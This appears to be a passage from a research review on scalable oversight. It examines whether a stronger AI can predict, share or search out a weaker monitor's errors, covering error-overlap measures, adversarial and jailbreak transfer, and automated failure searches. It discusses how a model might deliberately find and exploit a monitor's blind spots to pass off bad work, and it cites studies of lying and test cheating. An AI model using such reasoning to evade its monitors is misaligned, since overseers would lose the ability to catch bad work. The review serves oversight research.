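On five tests of misbehaviour and bias, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907. Two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the same data about Qwen and scored 0.684 and 0.647. (The paper's appendix lists Inkling-Small's best score as 0.663.) The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's internals helps.

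Access alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. GLM-5.3, another outside model, scored 0.828 from the transcripts without training on this data, much better than the two outside models that were trained on it. One of the five tests used transcripts in which the assistant falsely claimed to be human or to have run some code. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on that test, while the best versions of the two trained models scored around 0.6. A model can notice such claims without seeing inside the assistant, so something other than lack of access must have lowered the trained models' scores. They may have learned badly from the training.

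The observer's advantage over GLM-5.3 is about 0.08. It disappeared when both models reasoned in writing before giving a probability (0.823 against 0.822), although the researchers think the change in answer format lowered the observer's score. They tested only one target model.

They also ran a test closer to forecasting, in which a model read the user's prompt and chose the best description of the response that would follow. The observer was right 63% of the time, GLM-5.3 48% and the trained outsider 43%. The observer beat GLM-5.3 by only 8 percentage points on what the response would focus on, but by 25 points on which specific example or value it would name.

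| Study | What the forecaster had to predict | Target's forecast of itself | Outside model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of Llama 70B's short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or follow-ups would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | What Qwen3.6-27B's response would be like | 63% | 48% (untrained), 43% (trained) |
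| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether Qwen3.6-27B had misbehaved or shown bias (AUROC) | 0.907 | 0.828 (untrained), 0.684 (trained) |

Privileged access may help with some kinds of prediction and not with others, which would reconcile many of these results. The target is better at predicting which example it will choose or the second character of its answer, which often depend on quirks that nobody could guess from the prompt. Whether it will answer correctly depends heavily on how hard the question is, which another model can judge. Predicting whether the target will recall a particular fact seems to fall between these cases. Once the forecaster can see an answer, knowing the subject helps more than knowing the target, and a stronger model usually knows the subject better.

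This explanation doesn't account for every result. The observer had some of its largest gains in detecting when the assistant had adopted a user's opinion, and Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on a similar behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out another conflict. Belinda Li and others had found privileged access with the same pair of 8B models when the models had to predict the effect of hints planted in a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear when the range of behaviour is wider.

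An outside model that predicts a monitor's errors as well as the monitor itself can may still not predict them very well. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to rank four questions by how difficult each would be for them. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built to reason at length did no better than the others, at 68.3% against 68.7%. An outside model that only matched a monitor's ability to predict its own errors might therefore fall well short of flagging 60% of the monitor's mistakes while wrongly flagging only 5% of its correct verdicts.

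### Imagining a less able mind

A stronger model might also find a weaker one's mistakes by simulating its reasoning. Most of the evidence on whether models can do this comes from education, where developers want AI systems to anticipate students' errors.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and had them estimate how difficult the questions would be for students. The researchers compared the estimates with difficulty ratings based on real students' results, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation across models and four sets of questions was 0.28.

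Scores rose with ability from Llama 2 7B (0.04) to GPT-3.5 (0.24) and GPT-4.1 (0.44), but GPT-5 scored only 0.34. GPT-5 did best of all the models on a medical licensing exam but fell behind on the other subjects, most of all on SAT mathematics, where it scored 0.25 against GPT-4.1's 0.48. The more advanced models tended to rate everything as fairly easy, and the models agreed with each other more than with the students.

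Knowing too much seems to be part of the problem. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by over 90% of the models. A model that finds nearly everything easy can't use its own difficulties to judge what others will struggle with. Telling a model to answer as a weak student didn't help much, typically changing its accuracy by less than 1%. But averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates over several imagined levels of student raised its correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this averaged out noise, since the individual roles had erratic effects.

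*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) tested whether models could predict a student's wrong answer from a description of the student's misconception. It used school mathematics questions for which teachers had written wrong answers to match particular misconceptions. Models were much worse at choosing the answer that matched the described misconception than at solving the problems.

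Ross and Andreas then improved the models without any examples of real students' errors. A model invents a wrong answer, works out a misconception that could lead to it, and then tries to solve the problem as a student with that misconception. If it arrives at the same wrong answer, the misconception probably explains the answer, and the example gets more weight in training. This raised accuracy at simulating students by up to 9%. Models seem to be bad at simulating mistakes partly because they are rarely trained to do it, and developers can change that fairly easily.

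More capable models may also be getting better at hiding their knowledge. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that trainee and working teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a written profile of what it knows and misunderstands, and showing knowledge or insight outside that profile is called competence leakage. The researchers took situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and replayed them with five model setups. The more capable models generally leaked less often. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. With high effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions and slightly more in conversations.

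GPT-5.3-chat had already failed in every replayed situation, so the test was biased against that model and would miss any new situations in which a newer model leaks. Including the conversation also made a large difference. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat leaked again in 61.7% of trials when given only the question and in as many as 90% when given the conversation too.

Xu and colleagues' finding is more encouraging about capable models than the exam study's, but the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues told the models little about what a weak student would be like, while Xu and colleagues specified what each pupil knew and got wrong. The difference in results may be due to better models or to a better description of the pupil. A model can also stay in character and still make mistakes that no real pupil would make, so a low rate of leakage does not show that it could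 predict a pupil's errors.

These three studies concern human learners, so applying their findings to weak models is an inference. A weak language model probably learned from much of the same text as the stronger one, which could make its mistakes easier to predict than a ten-year-old's. But those mistakes may not follow from misconceptions that a teacher would recognise.

Todasco's pilot offers a little evidence about weak models. Early on, the forecasters overestimated the weak targets on the more complex problems, much as the models in the exam study overestimated students. They lowered their forecasts after seeing the weak targets fail. If strong models generally overestimate weaker ones, a strong model with no record of its monitor's verdicts would often predict that the monitor would catch work that the monitor would in fact pass.

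## Do strong and weak models have the same blind spots?

A stronger model can recognise a mistake by its monitor only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself. The number it can find therefore depends partly on how many mistakes the two models share.

### What changes when errors overlap

Suppose a weak model and a strong model judge the same 1,000 pieces of work. The weak model makes mistakes on 200 and the strong one on 100. If their mistakes are independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 pieces. If they tend to make mistakes on the same pieces, both might be wrong on 80.

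| | Independent errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models err | 20 | 80 |
| Only the weak model errs | 180 | 120 |
| Only the strong model errs | 80 | 20 |
| Neither model errs | 720 | 780 |

If the two models' errors are independent, the strong model can recognise 180 of the weak model's verdicts as mistakes. If they share 80 errors, it can recognise only 120, a third fewer, and the number of errors that neither model detects rises from 20 to 80.

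Those unnoticed errors matter when the strong model submits bad work that it believes is good. The weak model would catch 80 of the strong model's 100 mistakes if their errors were independent, but only 20 if it shared the other 80. So some overlap protects a monitor against a model that deliberately looks for its blind spots, but makes it worse at catching honest mistakes.

Overlap between the two models' errors gives only limited protection. Even if the weak model shared all 100 of the strong model's errors, it would make another 100 that the strong model could recognise. Overlap also doesn't keep a policy out of a blind spot during training, because a policy can end up there whether or not it can recognise the blind spot. If other judges have the same blind spot, they will accept the same answers.

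The strong model also can't tell where its monitor will err from the right answers alone. In both versions of the example, the strong model is right about 900 pieces. The weak model errs on 20% of those if the two models' errors are independent, and on 13% if the models share 80 errors.

### Measuring overlap

Raw agreement, the share of cases where two models are both right or both wrong, can be high even when their errors are independent. In the example, it is 74% with independent errors and rises only to 86% when the models share 80 errors.

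Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models often agree by chance. Two independent models agree on 50% of questions if each is right half the time, 82% if each is right 90% of the time, and 98% if each is right 99% of the time. The 80% agreement on factual questions in *Masked by Consensus* would be about what chance predicts for two models with 89% accuracy, but well above the 50% it predicts for two models with 50% accuracy.

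An earlier measure from research on image classifiers, error consistency, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. The measure is 0 for the independent models in the example, and (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46 for the models with 80 shared errors. It can't reach 1 when the models differ in accuracy. In the example, it would be 0.62 even if the weak model made all of the strong model's errors.

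Error consistency works for verdicts with two options, such as pass and flag, but not so well for multiple-choice questions. If two models are always wrong but always choose different wrong answers, it treats them as identical. It also ignores how confident the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed both problems with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form, but computes the two kinds of agreement differently:

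observed = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average over questions of 1 / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give option o, and the sum is over all of a question's options. For each model, a is the average probability it gives the right option, and n is the number of options. The term 1 / (n − 1) is the chance that two wrong models pick the same wrong option if each picks at random. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as much as independent models with their accuracies would, positive when they agree more, and negative when they agree less. CAPA reduces to error consistency when both models give firm pass-or-flag verdicts.

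### How much do real models share?

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 openly available models on two broad sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

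This result is about models of roughly equal ability. It suggests that two strong models from different companies share more errors than two weak ones do, but it doesn't show how many errors a weak monitor shares with a much stronger model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard whose questions have four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models were picking wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

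Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accuracy mattered even after allowing for these factors. The regression for Helm implies that two models from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. If one were that far above average and the other that far below, they would do so about 58% of the time. So a weak and a strong model seem to share wrong answers less often than two strong models do, but still much more often than chance.

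These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. They don't give the number of shared errors in the worked example, because a monitor that can only pass or flag has just one possible wrong verdict on each case. They are more relevant to a judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers, since it accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake.

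Kim and colleagues tested that kind of judge by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves. A weak judge of this kind would therefore reject a lot of a strong model's good work and still accept the mistakes the two models share.

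Models may make the same mistakes partly because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model.

Tieman and Markou (2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*) studied 38 newer models on ten benchmarks and accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong models would choose the same answer to a given question. They then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded that estimate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

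Most, but not all, of the shared failure disappeared. The average was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. The researchers measured structural similarity by how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. So two models that give similar-sounding answers to everyday questions do not necessarily share many errors.

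### Shared errors or hard questions?

That correction still leaves out a simple cause of overlap, which is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose the 1,000 pieces of work consist of 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones. The weak model errs on 5% of the easy pieces and 80% of the hard ones, which makes 200 errors. The strong model errs on 2.5% and 40%, which makes 100. If the errors are independent within each group, the models share

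800 × 0.05 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 1 + 64 = 65

errors. That is more than three times the 20 that their overall accuracies would predict, although neither model has any quirk in common with the other.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then looked for agreement that these could not explain. Much of the excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative.

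But the correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the models appeared independent. The method had estimated which questions were hard for OpenAI's models and attributed all their shared errors to that difficulty. The correlation returned as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a legitimate reason for agreeing and on which models are compared.

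If a strong model and its monitor share 65 errors, the strong model can't recognise those 65, whether they come from difficult tasks or shared training. The cause matters more to whoever chooses the monitor, because a monitor from another developer may avoid errors that come from shared training but will probably still have trouble with the same difficult tasks.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models from six families and found shared failures beyond what question difficulty predicted. They gave extra weight to cases in which two models failed on the same easy question, since difficulty is least likely to explain those. By contrast, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the largest component of shared error among its judges mainly reflected how hard an item was. However, it measured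 difficulty by the number of judges that erred, which makes a close match almost automatic. Real models probably share errors because of both difficulty and other factors, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

A study of forecasting seems to show much more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about world events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

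The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. Imagine two forecasters that pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, for events of which half turn out to happen. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is

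0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Two forecasters with nothing in common would score almost as high as the real models did, so the score is weak evidence of a shared blind spot. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of one.

### Judges and the models they resemble

If a judge shares a mistaken belief with the model it is judging, it will accept wrong answers based on that belief. Goel and colleagues looked for this effect with 9 judges and 39 other models. The models answered 8,707 questions in their own words, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing a reference solution. The researchers measured the similarity between judges and models separately, by running CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

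Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the judges. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models resemble a capable judge more and also deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was about 0.6 or more for every judge with fewer than 30 billion parameters and below 0.5 for every larger one. This is a concern for oversight because monitors are often small.

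These marks count both the right and the wrong answers that a judge accepted. Kuai and colleagues looked more directly at how much judges over-accept wrong answers. Judges did this more when they shared more unexpected failures with the model they were judging, with a correlation of 0.51 on a separate set of academic questions and 0.44 on mathematics problems. Neither study shows that the similarity caused the leniency. Testing that would require making a judge less similar to a model without making the judge less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

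Differences between models are also useful when a weak model trains a strong one. The usual explanation for the strong students' success in Burns and colleagues' experiments is that the students had already learned most of the right answers and the teacher's labels only elicited them. Goel and colleagues asked whether students also gain knowledge that only the teacher has. They trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 language tasks, using labels from four teachers with 1 to 3 billion.

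Student models gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

To separate the two explanations, they compared each student with its ceiling, the same model trained on correct labels. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the weak teacher got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge there. On questions that the weak teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had probably learned something from the teacher.

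| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Strong student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong student after training on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the last student gets right | 89.2% |

The last two rows differ by almost three percentage points. The difference consists of questions that the weak teacher got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. These correspond to the errors that only the strong model makes in the worked example, and they are the honest mistakes that a weak monitor could catch. However, the teachers had trained on the tasks first and were only a few times smaller than their students. A monitor that is much weaker than the model it checks may get fewer questions right that the stronger model gets wrong.

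### Why an input that misleads one model may mislead another

All the errors discussed so far arose on ordinary, unaltered questions. A stronger model might also produce unusual work that misleads its monitor. If it can't test that work on the monitor, its success depends on transfer, where an input that misleads one model also misleads another.

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. An adversarial example is a photograph altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Other classifiers often mislabel an example made for one classifier, including those with a different design and different training images.

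Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict an image's class but that a tiny change can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them. Since the patterns are in the data, separately trained classifiers are likely to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern will mislead every classifier that relies on it.

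In one experiment, researchers altered training images so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look exactly like a dog to a person. A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled images got 63.3% of normal test images right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

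Ilyas and colleagues also used one network to make a dataset of this kind, then trained five other designs on it. The first network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned the most from the dataset. We would expect this if the networks shared non-robust features, though five designs is a small sample.

Judges may rely on similar patterns. For example, tidy naming is probably a real sign of good code, but a programmer can tidy the names without fixing any faults. If several judges have learned to trust tidy names, the same faulty program could mislead all of them. This is only an analogy, because changes to names are easy to see, unlike the alterations to the images.

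### A two-dimensional example

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of a change's effect carries over from one model to another. Each model has a gradient at a given input, which is the direction of change that raises its error fastest. For small changes, the effect on the second model, as a share of the largest effect that a change of the same size could have on it, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

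(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The cosine similarity between two models' gradients is 1 if the models are sensitive to exactly the same change and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. If it is negative, the change that misleads the first model makes the second one more accurate.

Imagine three monitors that compute a suspicion score from two features of a piece of work, x and y:

- Monitor A computes 3x + 4y.
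- Monitor B computes 4x + 3y.
- Monitor C computes 4x − 3y.

All three monitors score a piece of bad work 4 points above their thresholds, so they all flag it. If the features change by a total distance of 1 in the direction that lowers A's score fastest, x falls by 0.6 and y by 0.8. A's score falls by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so A passes the work. B's score falls by 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so B passes it too. C's score changes by −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0, so C still flags it. The cosine is 0.96 between A and B and 0 between A and C.

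A and C might still have similar error rates on ordinary work, so you can't tell from error rates alone whether a blind spot will transfer. That depends on whether the two models respond to the same changes.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients were better aligned, when the second model was more sensitive to small changes in general, and when the first model was simple enough that retraining it on a new sample of data would not have changed its weak points much. The formula is exact only for linear models like these three monitors, but a language model is far from linear, and rewriting a report is not a small change.

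### Inputs and internal states

Later studies found kinds of adversarial examples that did not transfer, even between models of the same type. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to a model's input can transfer because different models receive the same input, while changes to its internal state usually don't, because each model stores information in its own way.

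A version of their proof works with Monitor A. Suppose A represents the features internally as (x, y) and applies the weights (3, 4). A second monitor, A*, represents them as (−y, x) and applies the weights (−4, 3). Its score is (−4) × (−y) + 3 × x = 3x + 4y, so the two monitors give the same score on every input. Any change to the work itself therefore changes both scores equally.

The change can instead be made inside the monitors, by subtracting 0.6 from the first internal number and 0.8 from the second. A's score falls by 5, as before, but A*'s score changes by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The same internal change completely misleads one monitor and has no effect on the other, even though nobody could tell the two apart by their verdicts.

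Gupta and colleagues also analyzed the case with more dimensions, where one network's internal state is a random rotation of the other's. The internal change is then as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the average size of its effect is about √(2 / (πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

Their experiments mostly agreed with this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Changes to the images misled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, but changes to deeper internal layers rarely carried over. Internal changes did carry over among 13 versions of one Llama model, which had received different amounts and kinds of extra training but still had very similar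 internal states. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers point out, so the proof is better for explaining the overall pattern than for predicting the result for a particular pair.

A stronger model can normally influence its monitor only through the work it submits, which changes the monitor's input, and that kind of change can transfer between models. But the proof assumes two networks that agree on every input, which isn't true of a strong model and its weak monitor. How well a misleading input would transfer between them depends on how similar their judgements are, and the studies of natural errors suggest that this similarity varies a lot from pair to pair.

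*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between language models that are more similar. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained identically except for the random seed can still have different weak points. A stronger model that knew one monitor's blind spots well could therefore still be wrong about those of a monitor retrained from scratch on the same data.

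## Can automated searches find a model's failures, and does retraining remove them?

A stronger model that doesn't know a monitor's blind spots can still search for them by trial and error. Developers already run searches like this on question-answering models to find and fix failures. The studies in this section didn't test monitors, but their results give some idea of how much better a model finds failures with feedback than by forecasting alone, and whether developers could remove a monitor's blind spots before a stronger model finds them.

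### How a search works

Most searches repeat the same loop:

1. One model, the searcher, writes a question, often by changing an earlier one.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A checker compares the answer with a reference that the developers trust more than the target.
4. The system stores the failures and groups similar ones together.
5. The results so far influence the next question.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, used the results to train the searcher. The searcher started as Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads text and images. It wrote questions about pictures and requested altered pictures from an image generator to find errors in PaliGemma2-3B. It earned a reward of 1 when the target's answer differed in meaning from the answer that a group of other models agreed on, and 0 otherwise. After training, 91.1% of its 20,000 attempts exposed an error, compared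 with 21.4% for the same model without this training when prompted to write difficult questions. The searcher was about as large as its target, so most of its success must have come from feedback rather than greater ability. A searcher of this size also found small, irrelevant changes to pictures that misled a target with 28 billion parameters.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a searcher in a similar way but also rewarded variety. Leaving out scaling factors, the reward for a question was

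variety × valid × (1 − correct) − (1 − valid)

Here "valid" is 1 if the question is well formed and the picture gives it one clear answer, and "correct" is 1 if the target answers it correctly. "Variety" is higher for questions that differ from earlier ones. The searcher therefore gained reward only from valid questions that the target got wrong, and lost reward for generating invalid ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both searcher and target, 47.6% of the valid questions exposed a failure, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning.

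The searcher's questions tested 126 different skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, compared with 109 for the best baseline. The paper's conclusion describes these numbers as counts of failures, but they include every skill tested, whether or not the target failed.

Removing the reward for variety raised the failure rate to 66.7%, but the searcher then reused a few question templates and covered only 108 skills. Developers repairing a model need many different failures, so they have to accept a lower failure rate from the search. A stronger model trying to get bad work past its monitor needs only one blind spot, so a lack of variety would not hinder it.

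Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, did not train their searcher. They gave the job to GPT-5.2, with access to web search and Python, and arranged its questions in a tree. Each question could lead to follow-ups on the same topic or on a new one. To decide which question to follow up next, the system computed a score for each:

share of follow-ups that the target failed + β × √(ln N / n)

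In this formula, n is the number of follow-ups tried from that question, N is the number tried in that part of the tree, and β controls how much the system favours questions with few follow-ups. Suppose β is 1 and N is 12. A question with 6 failures in 10 follow-ups scores 1.10, and one with 1 failure in 2 scores 1.61. The system would choose the second question despite its lower failure rate, because two follow-ups are too few to estimate that rate well.

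Huang and colleagues searched for failures in 12 models, using 100 questions for each of five benchmarks. The failure rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on language understanding to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on basic Python problems. The failures the search found in Llama formed 19 groups, compared with 4 for its failures on the original benchmarks. But many failures fitted no group, including half of those found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some may be isolated mistakes rather than blind spots.

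A developer can also look for weaknesses without writing new questions. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe the skill that each question in an existing benchmark requires, then sorted the questions into a tree of broad and narrow skills. A statistical test picked out the branches where the target model's accuracy fell clearly below a chosen threshold. For example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. Models also generally scored low on held-out questions from the branches marked as weak. This method takes little work and the benchmark supplies the right answers, but it can't find failures that the benchmark doesn't cover.

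| Study | Searcher | Target | How the researchers validated failures | Was the searcher stronger? | Failure rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma3-4B, trained on results | PaliGemma2-3B | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with people settling disagreements | About equal in size | 91.1% |
| Jain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B or 7B, trained on results | Three models, 3B to 8B | Gemini 3 Flash, with human checks on a sample | Only in some pairs | 29–54% |
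| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with tools | 12 models | GPT-5.2, using reference answers, with human checks on a sample | Yes | 31–90% |
| Zeng and colleagues | None | Several models, including Llama 3.1 8B | The benchmark's own scores | Does not apply | No new questions |

These failure rates aren't comparable across studies because the questions, targets and checkers all differ. Within Jain and colleagues' study, a more capable searcher exposed failures more often. Against an 8B target, 39.0% of the 7B searcher's valid questions exposed failures, compared with 29.4% of the 3B searcher's.

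In Liu's and Jain's studies, the strongest models checked the target's answers. Developers need a strong checker because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. A stronger model searching for its monitor's blind spots often wouldn't need a checker, because it may already know that its work is bad, especially if it made the work bad on purpose. It would then need only the monitor's verdict.

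### Why reported yields are often too high

A search records a failure whenever the checker rejects an answer, so a checker that rejects correct answers inflates the yield. Suppose the target gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the right ones. The search then reports

50 × 0.9 + 950 × 0.1 = 45 + 95 = 140

failures, of which only 32% are real. If the target had got 500 questions wrong, the same checker would also have reported 500 failures, and 90% of them would have been real. Inflation is therefore worst for accurate targets, which would include any monitor good enough to use.

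Training the searcher on the checker's verdicts can make the problem worse. If the searcher is rewarded every time the checker rejects an answer, it is also rewarded for questions that make the checker reject answers wrongly. It can therefore learn to find the checker's blind spots as well as the target's.

Liu and colleagues checked by hand 1,000 cases in which their target disagreed with the group of other models. The target had really failed in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% nobody could have answered the question from the picture. The 91.1% success rate counts every mismatch with the checkers' answer, so it probably includes some of these ambiguous or unanswerable questions. But even if only 81.3% of the trained searcher's finds were real and all of the untrained searcher's were, the trained searcher would still have exposed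 real errors in 74% of its attempts, compared with 21% for the untrained one.

In Jain and colleagues' study, human raters agreed with only 75% of the checker's verdicts on the target's answers. If every disagreement were a right answer that the checker had rejected, the true failure rate would be about 23% rather than the reported 47.6%. The checker probably also accepted some wrong answers, so the true rate is likely higher than 23%.

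Huang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with every comparison that GPT-5.2 made between an answer and its reference, but they judged only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. A model that never made a mistake would therefore appear to fail about 6% of the questions. Wrong references could account for more than a fifth of GPT-5.2's failures when it was itself the target, since it failed only 29% of the questions, but they hardly matter for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 86% of the questions in one set.

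The same study also tried other searchers. GPT-5.2's reported failure rate was 46% with Llama 3.3 70B as the searcher and 32% with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works with different searchers. The higher rate with Llama could also mean that Llama wrote more wrong reference answers, which would make GPT-5.2's right answers look like failures.

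Flawed human judgements can also make a search find weaknesses that aren't real. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. On one branch of the tree, which covered sensitive topics, the much weaker models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked above GPT-4. This happened because many of the requests were toxic and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

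### Does retraining on the failures work?

Retraining a model on the failures a search finds seems to improve it. Liu and colleagues generated one new question for each question in PaliGemma2-3B's original training set and trained the model on both. Its scores rose on all eight tasks, by 1.5 to 9.8 points. On questions about diagrams, its score rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, slightly above the 28B model's 84.6%.

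They also retrained Gemma3-4B, and compared the result with a copy trained on the same pictures but with ordinary questions.

| Benchmark | Before retraining | After ordinary questions | After the searcher's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE (imagined objects) | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

Extra training on the same pictures explains only a small part of the gains. But the improvement on POPE was tiny, so targeted questions help with some weaknesses more than others.

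Zeng and colleagues found a similar advantage in mathematics. Training Llama 3.1 8B on new problems that targeted its weak skills raised its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of general mathematics problems. A single model wrote the problems and solutions for both sets, so the difference came from what the problems were about.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding more failures to the retraining data helped only up to about 150 to 200 examples. Performance then slipped a little, perhaps because many of the failures were near-duplicates. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The researchers measured the improvement on questions that the original model had mostly failed. If that model's answers vary from run to run, it would have got some of those questions right on a second try without retraining.

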